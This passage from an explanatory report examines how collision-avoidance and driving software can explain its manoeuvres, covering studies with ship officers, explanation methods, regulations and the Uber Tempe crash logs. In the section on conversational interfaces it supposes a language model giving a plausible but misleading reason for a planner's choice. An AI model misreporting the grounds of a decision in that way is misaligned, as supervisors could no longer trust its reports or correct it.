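The assistant displayed its decision with importance scores for speed and rudder. An officer could see from these scores that the rudder mattered more than the speed, but not which vessel made a turn necessary or which rule applied.

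Respondents found the output easy to understand. They mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements of trust. Their trust was almost the same in both scenarios (p = 0.936). Everyone rated trust only after seeing the assistant, and no group saw its decisions without the scores, so the survey can't show whether the explanations affected trust.

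Few officers said that they had changed their minds after seeing the assistant. The median answer was 2 on a five-point scale, or "somewhat disagree". Their own assessments already agreed with the expected ones, so they had no reason to change them.

Ranjan and colleagues expect seafarers to be a fairly uniform group, but the survey supports this only weakly. It found no significant differences in trust by age or experience, but three of the five age groups had only ten members each, answers varied widely within some groups, and the difference between age groups in the ambiguous scenario was close to significant (p = 0.062).

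In written comments, respondents raised problems that the ratings did not capture. Some thought the assistant would give young officers confidence or save time for deeper analysis. Others feared that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic. They also mentioned faulty sensors, jammed or falsified satellite positions, and traffic in which one encounter leads to another.

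### Asking the ship a question

A screen shows the information its designers expected supervisors to want. A conversational interface would let an officer ask "Why not slow down instead?", so the software would not have to infer which alternative the officer had in mind. Philip Hodne and colleagues explore this approach in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (2024), which Jose and colleagues cite. Ships without crews could also use such an interface to answer radio calls from other vessels, but designers would have to decide whether callers may negotiate a manoeuvre or only ask about it.

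In the crossing encounter, if the ship could halve its speed at once instead of turning, it would pass about 2.1 miles from the other vessel, farther away than after the turn. A planner might still prefer the turn because the other crew would notice a change of course sooner than a change of speed. A language model asked to explain the choice might instead give the plausible but misleading answer that slowing down would have brought the vessels too close together. To give the planner's reason reliably, the interface would have to look up how the planner scored the two options and use the language model only to put the result into words.

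Conversation also takes time and attention. An officer who is watching the radar and talking to the master may prefer a symbol on the chart to a spoken sentence. Questions seem better suited to the quiet minutes before a manoeuvre or to a review afterwards.

### Would a supervisor catch a bad manoeuvre?

A supervisor's most important task is to stop wrong manoeuvres and leave correct ones alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend using signal detection theory to measure this, by counting how often people notice a real problem, miss one, raise a false alarm or correctly do nothing. As with measuring calibrated trust in cars, the experiment must include some bad decisions by the system.

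The crossing encounter could serve as a test case. The system might wrongly classify the other vessel as overtaking and therefore hold its course as the stand-on ship. A supervisor whose screen shows only the decision layer would see a straight track and a stand-on label, which would be correct in many encounters. The analysis layer would show that the system has classified a vessel ahead and to starboard as overtaking, which an experienced officer should recognise as impossible. Researchers could then measure how many supervisors intervene with each screen, and how many minutes remain when they do.

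In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) gave participants an imperfect but highly reliable aid for avoiding collisions in a simple simulation. Its recommendations sometimes came with a confidence measure that reflected how difficult the situation was. Such a measure can prompt a navigator to be careful, but it doesn't show what the aid has misunderstood. Jose and colleagues tested contrastive explanations, which do give reasons, but with only four officers.

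## How can a ship's collision-avoidance system explain a manoeuvre?

The layered screens in the experiment with 34 navigators can show an officer which vessel made a turn necessary, but not why the software preferred that turn to another. Whether software can give this reason depends on how it makes decisions. A planner that adds up penalties for each option produces numbers that someone can compare, but a neural network that has learned to steer by trial and error does not, so researchers either imitate it with a simpler model or change its design.

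### Imitating a docking controller

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tried imitation on a neural network that docks a ship in a simulated Trondheim harbour. The simulation has no other traffic and does not apply the COLREGs, but the ship must reach its berth without touching the quay. The network learned from rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning) over about six million steps. Its inputs describe the ship's position relative to the berth, its heading and speed, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Its five outputs are the forces of three thrusters and the angles of the two that can rotate.

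Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, built a linear model tree that runs alongside this controller. At each branch, the tree compares one input with a threshold, for example whether the nearest obstacle is more than 20 metres away. The branches lead to a leaf, which contains a simple formula for each output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + C

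Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights and C is a constant.

To fit the tree, an algorithm starts from a record of what the controller did in many situations. It tries a range of thresholds for each input, fits a formula to the data on either side of each threshold, and keeps the split with the smallest value of

loss(left) + loss(right)

The loss is the mean squared difference between the tree's outputs and the controller's. The algorithm keeps splitting until it reaches a maximum number of leaves or finds no split that reduces the loss. It can add more branches near the berth, where docking takes intricate manoeuvres, than in open water. But it never reconsiders a split, so it may miss a good split that only becomes available after a poor one.

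The resulting tree had 681 leaves, and its average errors were between 7.6 and 9.3 per cent of each output's range. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) improved on this in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*. They made the algorithm split on the inputs in a fixed order, starting with position and heading, then the nearest obstacle, and then speed. The table compares the trees in that paper.

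| Order of inputs | Leaves | Average error, across the five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Fixed | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |
| Fixed | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |

Some errors were much larger than the averages. For one of the rotating thrusters, the 312-leaf tree was wrong by 3.6 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 7.8 kilonewtons.

A tree can also steer the ship by itself, which gives another test of how well it imitates the controller. The 681-leaf tree failed to dock about 3 per cent more often than the controller did. In one published run along the edge of the harbour, the controller docked successfully, while the captions record failures for all three of the later trees. (For a second difficult run, the captions again record three failures, but the text reports that the 100- and 312-leaf trees succeeded.)

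This test is harder than the tree's intended use, which is to explain manoeuvres rather than steer. Errors accumulate when the tree steers because each one moves the ship, but a tree used only for explanation receives the ship's true position at every step, so its errors don't carry over to the next.

The 681-leaf tree differed most from the controller in runs where the controller itself failed, which is more worrying because those runs most need an explanation. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large difference could set off an alarm for a supervisor. The display could also withhold the tree's explanation at such moments, because it doesn't match what the controller is doing.

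### What the tree leaves out

The explanation consists of an importance score for each input, which comes from the formula in the current leaf:

I_f = w_f x_f / Σ |w_j x_j|

Suppose a leaf sets a thruster's force, in kilonewtons, to 0.1 times the distance to the berth in metres, minus 10 times the speed in metres per second, plus 20. At 40 metres and 0.5 metres per second, the force is

4 − 5 + 20 = 19

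The scores are 4/9 (44 per cent) for distance and −5/9 (−56 per cent) for speed. They leave out the constant, although it is larger than the total force. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't give an explanation for a leaf that contains only a constant.

The scores also leave out the branches. Suppose the ship reached this leaf because an obstacle was less than 15 metres away, and the neighbouring leaf, for obstacles farther away, has a constant of 60. The obstacle then reduced the force by 40 kilonewtons, yet its score is zero. An officer who wanted to know why the ship was approaching so gently would not learn about the obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues agree that the branches matter, but warn against simply adding them to the explanation, because a tree can contain irrelevant splits.

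The formula also gives a low score to any input close to zero, whatever its weight. Once the ship had reached the berth, the obstacle's distance and direction had the highest importance scores in the 681-leaf tree. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct because those inputs were changing while the ship's position relative to the berth was almost constant. But that position is measured from the berth, so it was also close to zero and would have scored low even if the controller had been highly sensitive to it.

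For developers, the team plots the scores for every input and output over time. Officers would see a simpler display with four scores, for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading. The software calculates these by adding up the sizes of the separate scores without their signs, so an officer could see that the obstacle mattered, but not whether it increased or reduced the thrust. A hurried reader could also easily mistake a high velocity score for a sign that the ship is moving fast. Gjærum and colleagues did not test either display on users.

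Even the 100-leaf tree is too large for a person to understand as a whole, though a developer can follow one path through it. The network still docks the ship better than the trees do. If a tree docked it equally well, the tree could replace the network, and the formulas would then describe the actual controller. A follow-up, *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022), uses counterfactuals instead of importance scores and requires explanations for live operations to be produced in real time.

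### Danger multiplied by attention

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, designed a controller whose own networks supply the explanation. It steers a simulated 340-metre ship through traffic towards a waypoint. Every five seconds it chooses a rudder angle of up to 5 degrees to either side, but it can't change the ship's speed.

The system has two networks. The actor chooses the rudder angle, and the critic estimates the value of that choice, which is the expected total reward from then on, with later rewards counting for less. During training, the critic learns from the rewards the ship receives, and the actor learns to choose angles with high estimated values.

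The ship receives rewards for heading towards the waypoint and penalties when another vessel enters a zone that extends about 2.2 kilometres ahead, 1.1 kilometres to starboard, and half a kilometre to port and astern. The penalty grows as the vessel moves deeper into the zone, and is heavier while the danger is rising than while it is falling. The zone is larger to starboard than to port, but no reward or penalty depends on the COLREGs themselves, so the system has no rule to cite when explaining a manoeuvre.

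An ordinary critic produces a single value, from which nobody can tell which vessel is causing concern. Yoshioka and Hashimoto's critic adds up separate parts:

Q = Q_waypoint + Q_ship 1 + Q_ship 2 + …

Each ship's part receives only the rudder angle and data about that ship. The lower the part's value, the greater the danger from that ship. The critic learns the parts by fitting their sum to the total reward, so it needs no separate reward for each one.

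Adding the parts may make the display understate the danger from ships in combination. With one vessel on each side, for example, turning away from either can mean turning towards the other. The part for the port vessel includes no information about the starboard vessel, so it can't reflect the missing escape route.

The actor computes attention with a small network that compares each ship's data with the data for the others and gives each ship a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the actor chooses a rudder angle based on the weighted average of its encodings of the ships. It learns the weights along with everything else, since better weights lead to choices to which the critic assigns a higher value.

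Because the weights always add up to 1, some ship gets attention even when there is nothing to avoid. In one simulation, an overtaking ship received almost all of it after the risk of collision had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply the two quantities:

intention = danger × attention

They colour the other ships' tracks according to the result. The table gives an invented example, with danger written as a positive number.

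| Other ship | Danger | Attention | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker ahead | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| Ferry to starboard | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| Cargo ship, already passed | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Fishing boat, approaching | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The product of danger and attention is reasonable for the tanker, the ferry and the cargo ship. But the fishing boat, the most dangerous vessel, gets the same product as the harmless cargo ship because the actor gives it almost no attention. A supervisor would most need to know about this combination of high danger and low attention, and would notice it only if the screen showed the two values separately.

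### Does the product explain the rudder angle?

While the ship is sailing, only the actor sets the rudder angle. The critic influenced the actor's training, but its estimate of danger is not used to set the angle. The critic's assessment of another ship may not match the actor's response to it, and the product would then combine that assessment with behaviour it does not match.

Attention affects the choice, but as with the heat maps for cars, a large weight shows only that data about the ship reached the later calculation, not what the actor did with it. Deleting one ship from the input and seeing whether the rudder angle changes would test this directly. This should be easy, because the actor accepts any number of ships. Yoshioka and Hashimoto don't report such a test.

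They do offer a second measure of intention, which compares the chosen rudder angle a with keeping the rudder straight:

priority = Q(a) − Q(0)

They calculate this separately for the waypoint and for the other ships. In one simulation, the ship turned right after 600 seconds, and the priority of collision avoidance rose. By 750 seconds it was turning left, and the waypoint's priority had risen while that of collision avoidance had fallen. The changes suggest that the ship first got out of the way and then returned to its route. This measure is easier to interpret than the product because it specifies an alternative, although an officer may have had a different one in mind.

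The two measures gave similar results at around 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds, so at least one of them must have been an incomplete account of what the controller was doing. Yoshioka and Hashimoto leave expert evaluation of the measures to future work.

All of their tests took place in simulation. In training, the ship met up to six others at a time, most of them on courses that would bring them close within 10 to 30 minutes. The published examples show the trained system keeping other vessels out of its zone, but the paper gives no success rate over many encounters. No seafarers took part. The headline of Osaka Metropolitan University's announcement, *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025), therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Hashimoto is more cautious in the text, expressing only the belief that explaining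 the system's judgements can earn maritime workers' trust.

### Reporting the cost that improves most

Jose and colleagues had an easier starting point, because their planner already adds up seven named costs for each candidate route and chooses the route with the lowest total. The costs cover collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, transitions, departures from the autopilot's speed and course, and changes from the previous speed and course.

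The system explains a manoeuvre by comparing the chosen route with two alternatives, called foils. One is always the ship's original course. The other is the best-scoring candidate route with a particular characteristic, such as a turn to port, a lower speed, or a smaller change of course. Using the best-scoring candidate keeps the comparison fair, since almost any manoeuvre looks good next to a reckless one. Jose and colleagues picked the characteristic for each scenario themselves, choosing ones that a seafarer would be likely to ask about.

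For each cost f in a traffic situation S, the software calculates

difference = f(S, τ*) − f(S, τ′)

It discards every cost whose difference is zero or positive, and reports the one with the most negative difference. Unless the totals are tied, at least one difference is always negative, because the chosen route has the lowest total.

The following example uses invented numbers and only three costs.

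| Cost | Chosen turn to starboard | Original course | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 0.5 | 12 | 1 |
| Rule compliance | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Deviation from route | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 14 | 10 |

Compared with the original course, the chosen turn lowers collision risk by 11.5 and the rule penalty by 2, so the system cites collision risk. Compared with the turn to port, it lowers collision risk by 0.5 and the rule penalty by 6, so the system cites rule compliance. A penalty of 6 means little to an officer, so the software looks up a related detail, such as the distance at the closest point of approach or the rule number, and inserts it into a prepared sentence.

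The factor that improved most may not be the one that decided the choice. If the planner ignored collision risk, the original course would win by 2 to 3, so collision risk was necessary for the decision to leave that course. But if the planner ignored the rules, the starboard turn would still beat the port turn by 3.5 to 4. An officer who read that the head-on rule was why the ship did not turn to port might wrongly infer that it would have turned to port without the rule.

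### The costs that it never mentions

The system's explanation leaves out any cost on which the chosen manoeuvre is worse than the alternative. In the example, the starboard turn has a deviation cost of 3 and the original course has none, but the officer reads only that the turn is safer. This omission is harmless because anyone can see on the chart that the ship is leaving its route.

Jose and colleagues limit each comparison between routes to one cost to avoid overloading the officer. This can hide a greater risk that the planner accepted to save time. Suppose the chosen route has a collision cost of 4 and a deviation cost of 1, and the alternative has a collision cost of 1 and a deviation cost of 5. The planner picks the first route because its total cost is 5 rather than 6. The system would correctly report that this route stays closer to the planned course, but it would not add that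 the alternative was safer, which a supervisor would need to know to reject the manoeuvre. A second line giving the cost that worsened most would add only a few words.

### Do the labels match the costs?

The reported costs come from the planner itself, but their labels can still mislead. The planner is based on work by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*. In its original form, the collision cost for a vessel that comes within a set safety distance is proportional to

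(relative speed)² × (safe distance / distance)⁴ / time until then

with the exponents that Johansen and colleagues consider typical. Suppose two routes both pass another vessel at 400 metres and at the same relative speed, one in five minutes and the other in ten. The earlier encounter costs twice as much. But the measure that Jose and colleagues display for collision risk is the distance at the closest point of approach, so a message based on it would compare 400 metres with 400 metres.

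The original planner also penalises course changes to port more heavily than changes to starboard, because the COLREGs favour starboard turns. If a version of the planner keeps this difference, the penalty for departing from the autopilot's course includes part of the effect of the rules. The system might then report that a starboard turn involves less deviation than a port turn, even though both are 30 degrees and the penalties differ because of the rules.

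The original formula also combines collision risk and rule breaches for each vessel at each future moment, then keeps only the highest result. Suppose holding course would break a rule involving a ferry and risk a collision with a tanker. If the tanker produces the higher figure, the breach involving the ferry doesn't affect the result, so citing it as a reason would be false. Jose and colleagues avoid this by treating collision risk and rule breaches as separate terms in a sum. Their method would need changes before it could explain a planner that uses the original formula.

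The engineers' tuning also affects the explanation. If they cut the weight on rule compliance in the example to one-twentieth, the port turn's rule cost would fall from 6 to 0.3. The planner would still turn to starboard, but the explanation would now give collision risk as the reason against turning to port. Both explanations would accurately reflect the planner's weights at the time. Johansen and colleagues stress that engineers must consider economics, ethics and law when choosing these weights. An officer reading the explanation can't see the weights they chose.

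The planner can compare only the routes it simulates. Johansen and colleagues propose at least 13 course changes, in 15-degree steps, and four propulsion settings, for 52 combinations. With that set, an officer could find out why the planner chose 30 degrees rather than 15, but not why it chose 30 rather than 20.

### What four officers did with the explanations

To give the officer time to read the explanation, the software simulates the traffic ahead in five-second steps until the planner would first leave the original course. It then explains that future decision. If another vessel turns in the meantime, the planner may decide differently, and the explanation will be out of date.

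Jose and colleagues showed the system to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level certificates as deck officers. In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, the participants watched videos of four encounters in calm water, two with one other vessel and two with two others. The other vessels kept straight on and never gave way. The chart showed the proposed route, the original route and one alternative, with the explanations beside it. Participants could pause and rewind before they accepted or declined the manoeuvre.

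All four participants accepted the manoeuvres in Trials 1 and 2, and three accepted the one in Trial 4. In Trial 3, where two vessels approached head-on, three declined. They wanted to contact the other vessels and then carry out a different manoeuvre that would break a COLREG rule. The fourth accepted, and one participant said that seeing the alternative had made it easier to accept the proposal in that trial.

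An officer may understand why the planner follows the rule and still prefer to agree on something else by radio, so the refusals don't show that the explanations failed. The planner can't simulate a radio call, so the system couldn't compare its proposal with what these officers wanted to do. The study also had no group that saw the same routes without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's decision.

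In the questionnaire, participants generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre, which is the decision a supervisor has to make. The lack of some usual bridge tools, such as radar plotting and a live camera view, may have contributed to their doubts.

The answers also suggested that the explanations added to workload, but this evidence is indirect because the study asked how they affected participants' ability to react quickly and did not use a standard workload scale. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the chart was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations may work best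 on demand, or only in complicated encounters. They also warn that some of the favourable ratings may reflect the system's novelty.

Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One considered slower speeds an unnecessary alternative, since ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Another expected comparisons to be more useful on large ships, which respond slowly and can't easily correct a poor choice. The study couldn't test that suggestion because it simulated a highly manoeuvrable eight-metre boat.

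### Comparing the explanations

The three methods explain different decisions, and their developers tested them in different ways, so the results can't show which is best. The methods can still be compared by how directly each explanation comes from the decision and by what an officer could do with it.

| | Linear model tree | Danger × attention | Cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Thruster settings while docking | Rudder angle in traffic | Choice of route in traffic |
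| Source of the explanation | An imitation of the controller | The actor's attention and the critic's estimate of danger | Costs that the planner compared |
| What the officer sees | Importance of four kinds of input | A value for each nearby ship | One advantage over each of two alternatives |
| Main omission | Branches and constants | What the actor does about each ship | Costs on which the choice is worse |
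| Officers in the tests | None | None | Four |

The cost comparison is arguably the most faithful of the three explanations, because the planner would have chosen differently if the totals had been different. It is also the only one that gives a reason an officer can dispute. If the screen lists a port turn as breaking the head-on rule, an officer who can see that the other vessel is crossing will know that the system has misclassified the encounter.

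Importance scores are harder to dispute, because an officer who reads that the obstacle accounted for 60 per cent of a thruster setting has no independent figure to compare it with. The same is true of the scores for speed and rudder in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. A developer can make better use of the scores, for example by looking for moments when a nearby obstacle appears to have no effect on how the controller docks.

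The values for each ship are somewhere in between. They don't explain why the ship turned to starboard rather than to port, but if the screen showed danger and attention separately, they could help an officer notice a vessel that the controller was giving too little attention. For that purpose, an early, rough indication may be more useful than a complete explanation.

The cost comparison works only for planners with separate, named costs, which most learned controllers lack. Yoshioka and Hashimoto's critic might allow a similar comparison for a learned controller, because the critic's value is also a sum of parts. Engineers could use the critic to score both the chosen rudder angle and the one the officer had in mind, then report the ship for which the scores differ most. They would still have to show that the actor's choices follow the critic's values closely enough for the explanation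 to be true.

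## What do regulators and accident investigators require?

Regulators have mostly asked companies for proof that a vehicle is safe and a record of what it did. Published accounts of the main rules don't mention any duty to explain a particular manoeuvre. Regulators and accident investigators can take months and demand a company's files, whereas a ship's officer who doubts a planned turn needs the planner's reason within minutes.

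### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The texts share most of their technical content. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law. Both texts cover Level 3 cars and above.

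Regulation No. 185, the binding text, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told member countries that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would do so in about a month.

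Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this mainly with a safety case, a document that makes claims about the system and supports them with arguments and evidence. Regulators audit the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and its tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these methods than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

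A safety case gives reasons to believe that a system is safe in general. A company might argue that its cars yield to pedestrians because they did so in 99.99 per cent of a million simulated crossings. That argument wouldn't help a passenger find out why the car stopped this morning, or an investigator find out why it failed to stop in one of the other hundred cases.

### What the recorder stores

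The UN rules also require each car to carry a data storage system for automated driving. Many cars already have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed around the time of a crash. The legal definition of this data on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, excludes audio and video. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that event data recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may record nothing when a car hits a cyclist.

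Chen and Hynd work at TRL, a British transport research company, and advised the UK government on what the new recorder should store. Their design logs when certain events happen, such as the automated system taking control, asking the driver to take over, beginning an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. A collision or a similar trigger also starts a more detailed recording of the car's movements, its surroundings and any faults. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in April 2026 that would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

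The UN's stated aim for these recorders is that investigators can use the data "to establish the cause of any crash" (quoted in Doherty, 2021). Chen and Hynd describe a narrower set of questions, including "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" Their framework also compares the system's intended action with its actual one. This could show, for example, that the planner selected braking but the brakes responded late.

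Suppose instead that a car brakes hard with nothing in its way and a cyclist runs into the back of it. The record would show that the automated system was in control and that the brakes had no fault, and the images would show no obstacle. Investigators would know that the software was wrong to brake, but they would need outputs from inside the software to find out whether it had detected a pedestrian who wasn't there or misjudged a parked car.

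Owners would see even less under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. It requires the car's display to be able to show when automated driving was switched on and off, but restricts access to the exact times to protect personal data.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar safety standard, that of careful and competent human drivers. It makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how each type of vehicle drives. Ministers still have to write much of the detail in secondary legislation, and the government says it aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

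The Act creates inspectors who will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. It also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information they have required. A company therefore risks prosecution if it knowingly gives them a false account of why its car failed to stop. But the offence doesn't guarantee that the account is faithful, because an engineer who sincerely believes a misleading heat map isn't lying.

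As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for public comments on the draft UN template. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the draft's contents as driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but does not mention explanations.

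NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if automated driving or Level 2 assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. It first issued this order in 2021 and amended it in 2025. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. Each report includes facts such as speed and location, and a written narrative. The narrative is the closest thing in the report to an explanation, but the company writes it and can ask NHTSA to keep it from the public as confidential business information.

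### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act might seem the obvious place to find a duty to explain, since it imposes transparency, record-keeping and human oversight on high-risk AI. But as adopted in 2024, it mostly leaves cars and ships' equipment to older laws. Section B of its Annex I lists the EU's rules on approving vehicle types and its directive on marine equipment. For high-risk AI in products under those laws, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly: Article 6(1), which defines the category, Articles 102 to 109, which amend the older laws, and Article 112, on reviewing the Act. (Article 57, on supervised testing schemes, can also apply in some cases.)

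The amendments oblige the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the older laws. One of those requirements is that users can interpret a system's output. When the Commission revises its existing rules for approving automated cars, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), it could add a duty to explain the cars' decisions. Until it does, carmakers have no such duty under the AI Act's high-risk chapter.

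The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for uses on a separate list, such as decisions about jobs and credit. It wouldn't help a passenger who wants to know why a car braked. According to guidance from the University of York, such laws, including the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection rules, are too general because they don't specify what particular technologies and groups of people need, especially in autonomous driving.

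IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, is more specific. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for separate groups, including users, bystanders, certifiers and accident investigators. To reach level 3 for users, a system must be able to briefly explain what it has just done when a user asks. At level 4, it must also be able to answer questions about what it would do in a given situation. Companies that adopt the standard can choose which level to aim for.

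### Ships record the bridge, but software doesn't talk

The international convention on safety at sea requires voyage data recorders on passenger ships and on other ships of at least 3,000 gross tonnage that sail internationally. Recorders fitted since July 2014 must store the ship's position, speed and heading, the radar picture, orders to the rudder and engine, radio calls and sound from the bridge. Their protected capsules must hold at least 48 hours of data, and a separate memory must hold 30 days.

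The sound recording often gives investigators the crew's reasons. If an officer says "He'll pass astern of us" and holds course, investigators learn that the officer noticed the other ship but misjudged it. Software that makes the same mistake leaves no such remark. On a ship without a crew, the bridge microphones would record no conversation, and the useful discussion might take place in a remote operations centre hundreds of miles away.

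The IMO has been writing a code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code. In June 2025 its Maritime Safety Committee scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one for entry into force on 1 January 2032. The drafts set goals and leave designers some freedom in how to meet them. They also keep a human master responsible for the ship, whether or not the master is on board. A master can hardly be responsible for a planner's choices if nobody can question them, so one could argue that the code creates a need for explanations even where it doesn't mention them.

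For a planner that adds up costs, storing the reasons would be cheap. Take the 52 combinations of course and speed that Johansen and colleagues propose and the seven costs that Jose and colleagues use. That makes 364 numbers every five seconds, or

364 × 17,280 ≈ 6.3 million numbers a day

At four bytes each, the planner's scores take up about 25 megabytes a day, less than a minute of video on many phones. If they were saved, investigators could look up how the planner scored every alternative, including those the officer never saw.

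### What the logs showed in Tempe

The clearest example of how investigators can use such internal records is a car crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, and logged the output of each. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its report in November 2019. The table gives the main steps in the NTSB's reconstruction.

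| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement and plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
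| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the path; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the path; too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car starts to slow down and sounds an alarm |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, when the car was about 110 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Misclassifying her, for example as a bicycle, need not have been fatal, because a car should avoid hitting bicycles too.

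The more serious fault was in how the software used the labels. Each time the classification changed, the prediction stage discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, roughly the width of two lanes, and the discarded positions revealed this movement.

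The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but took no action for one second. Uber had added this delay because the system raised many false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber designed the software to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually if hard braking couldn't prevent a collision. Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

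A rough calculation shows how much each fault mattered. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, or 19.7 metres per second. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needed

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

to stop. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was about 51 metres away, so a correct prediction at that point would have left room to stop. At 1.2 seconds it was only about 23 metres away. Immediate full braking would no longer have prevented the collision, but would have cut the speed of impact from 39 to below 20 miles per hour.

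The log showed a second without braking, but investigators needed Uber's account of its design to learn that the delay was deliberate. Uber also replayed the sensor data through a revised version of the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking about four seconds before impact.

### Who was to blame?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. Uber contributed through its poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against people paying less attention to a system that usually works. In March 2019, eight months before the report, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

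The Tempe crash therefore supports both sides of the argument about explanations. Engineers learned from the logs what to repair, which they could not have learned from the car's video. But the findings about responsibility were based mostly on what people had done, and investigators could have established much of that without knowing how the software classified a bicycle.

### The same crash with an end-to-end model

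If an end-to-end model had been driving, the seven seconds of camera images in the proposed UN rules would cover the whole sequence in the table. Investigators would see Herzberg in the images and a planned path that ran straight through her, but they might find no classification, predicted movement or one-second delay between the two.

Investigators could still rerun an exact copy of the model on images edited to move Herzberg, remove her or take away her bicycle, as long as flaws in the edited images didn't distort the result. Besides the basic record of events, they would need every camera view at full quality, the car's recent movement and the software version the car was running that night, which a company that updates its cars every few weeks might not have kept.

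A company could also log any labels or sentences the model outputs. Uber's software based its predictions on its classifications, but an end-to-end model's path may not depend on its labels.

NHTSA faced a related problem in October 2025, when it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with driver-supervised "Full Self-Driving" software. Drivers had reported that cars ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Tesla had described version 12 of this software as a single end-to-end network for driving in cities. NHTSA planned to examine whether the software could detect traffic signals, display them to the driver and respond to them properly. If a car with a modular system displayed a red light but drove through it, that would suggest a fault in the planner. Investigators could learn much less from the same evidence in an end-to-end system, because the displayed light may come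 from an output that has no influence on the driving.

A regulator can conclude that a car that runs red lights shouldn't be on the road without knowing why it runs them. The regulator can count how often this happens, require a correction and count again.

### Are records and tests enough?

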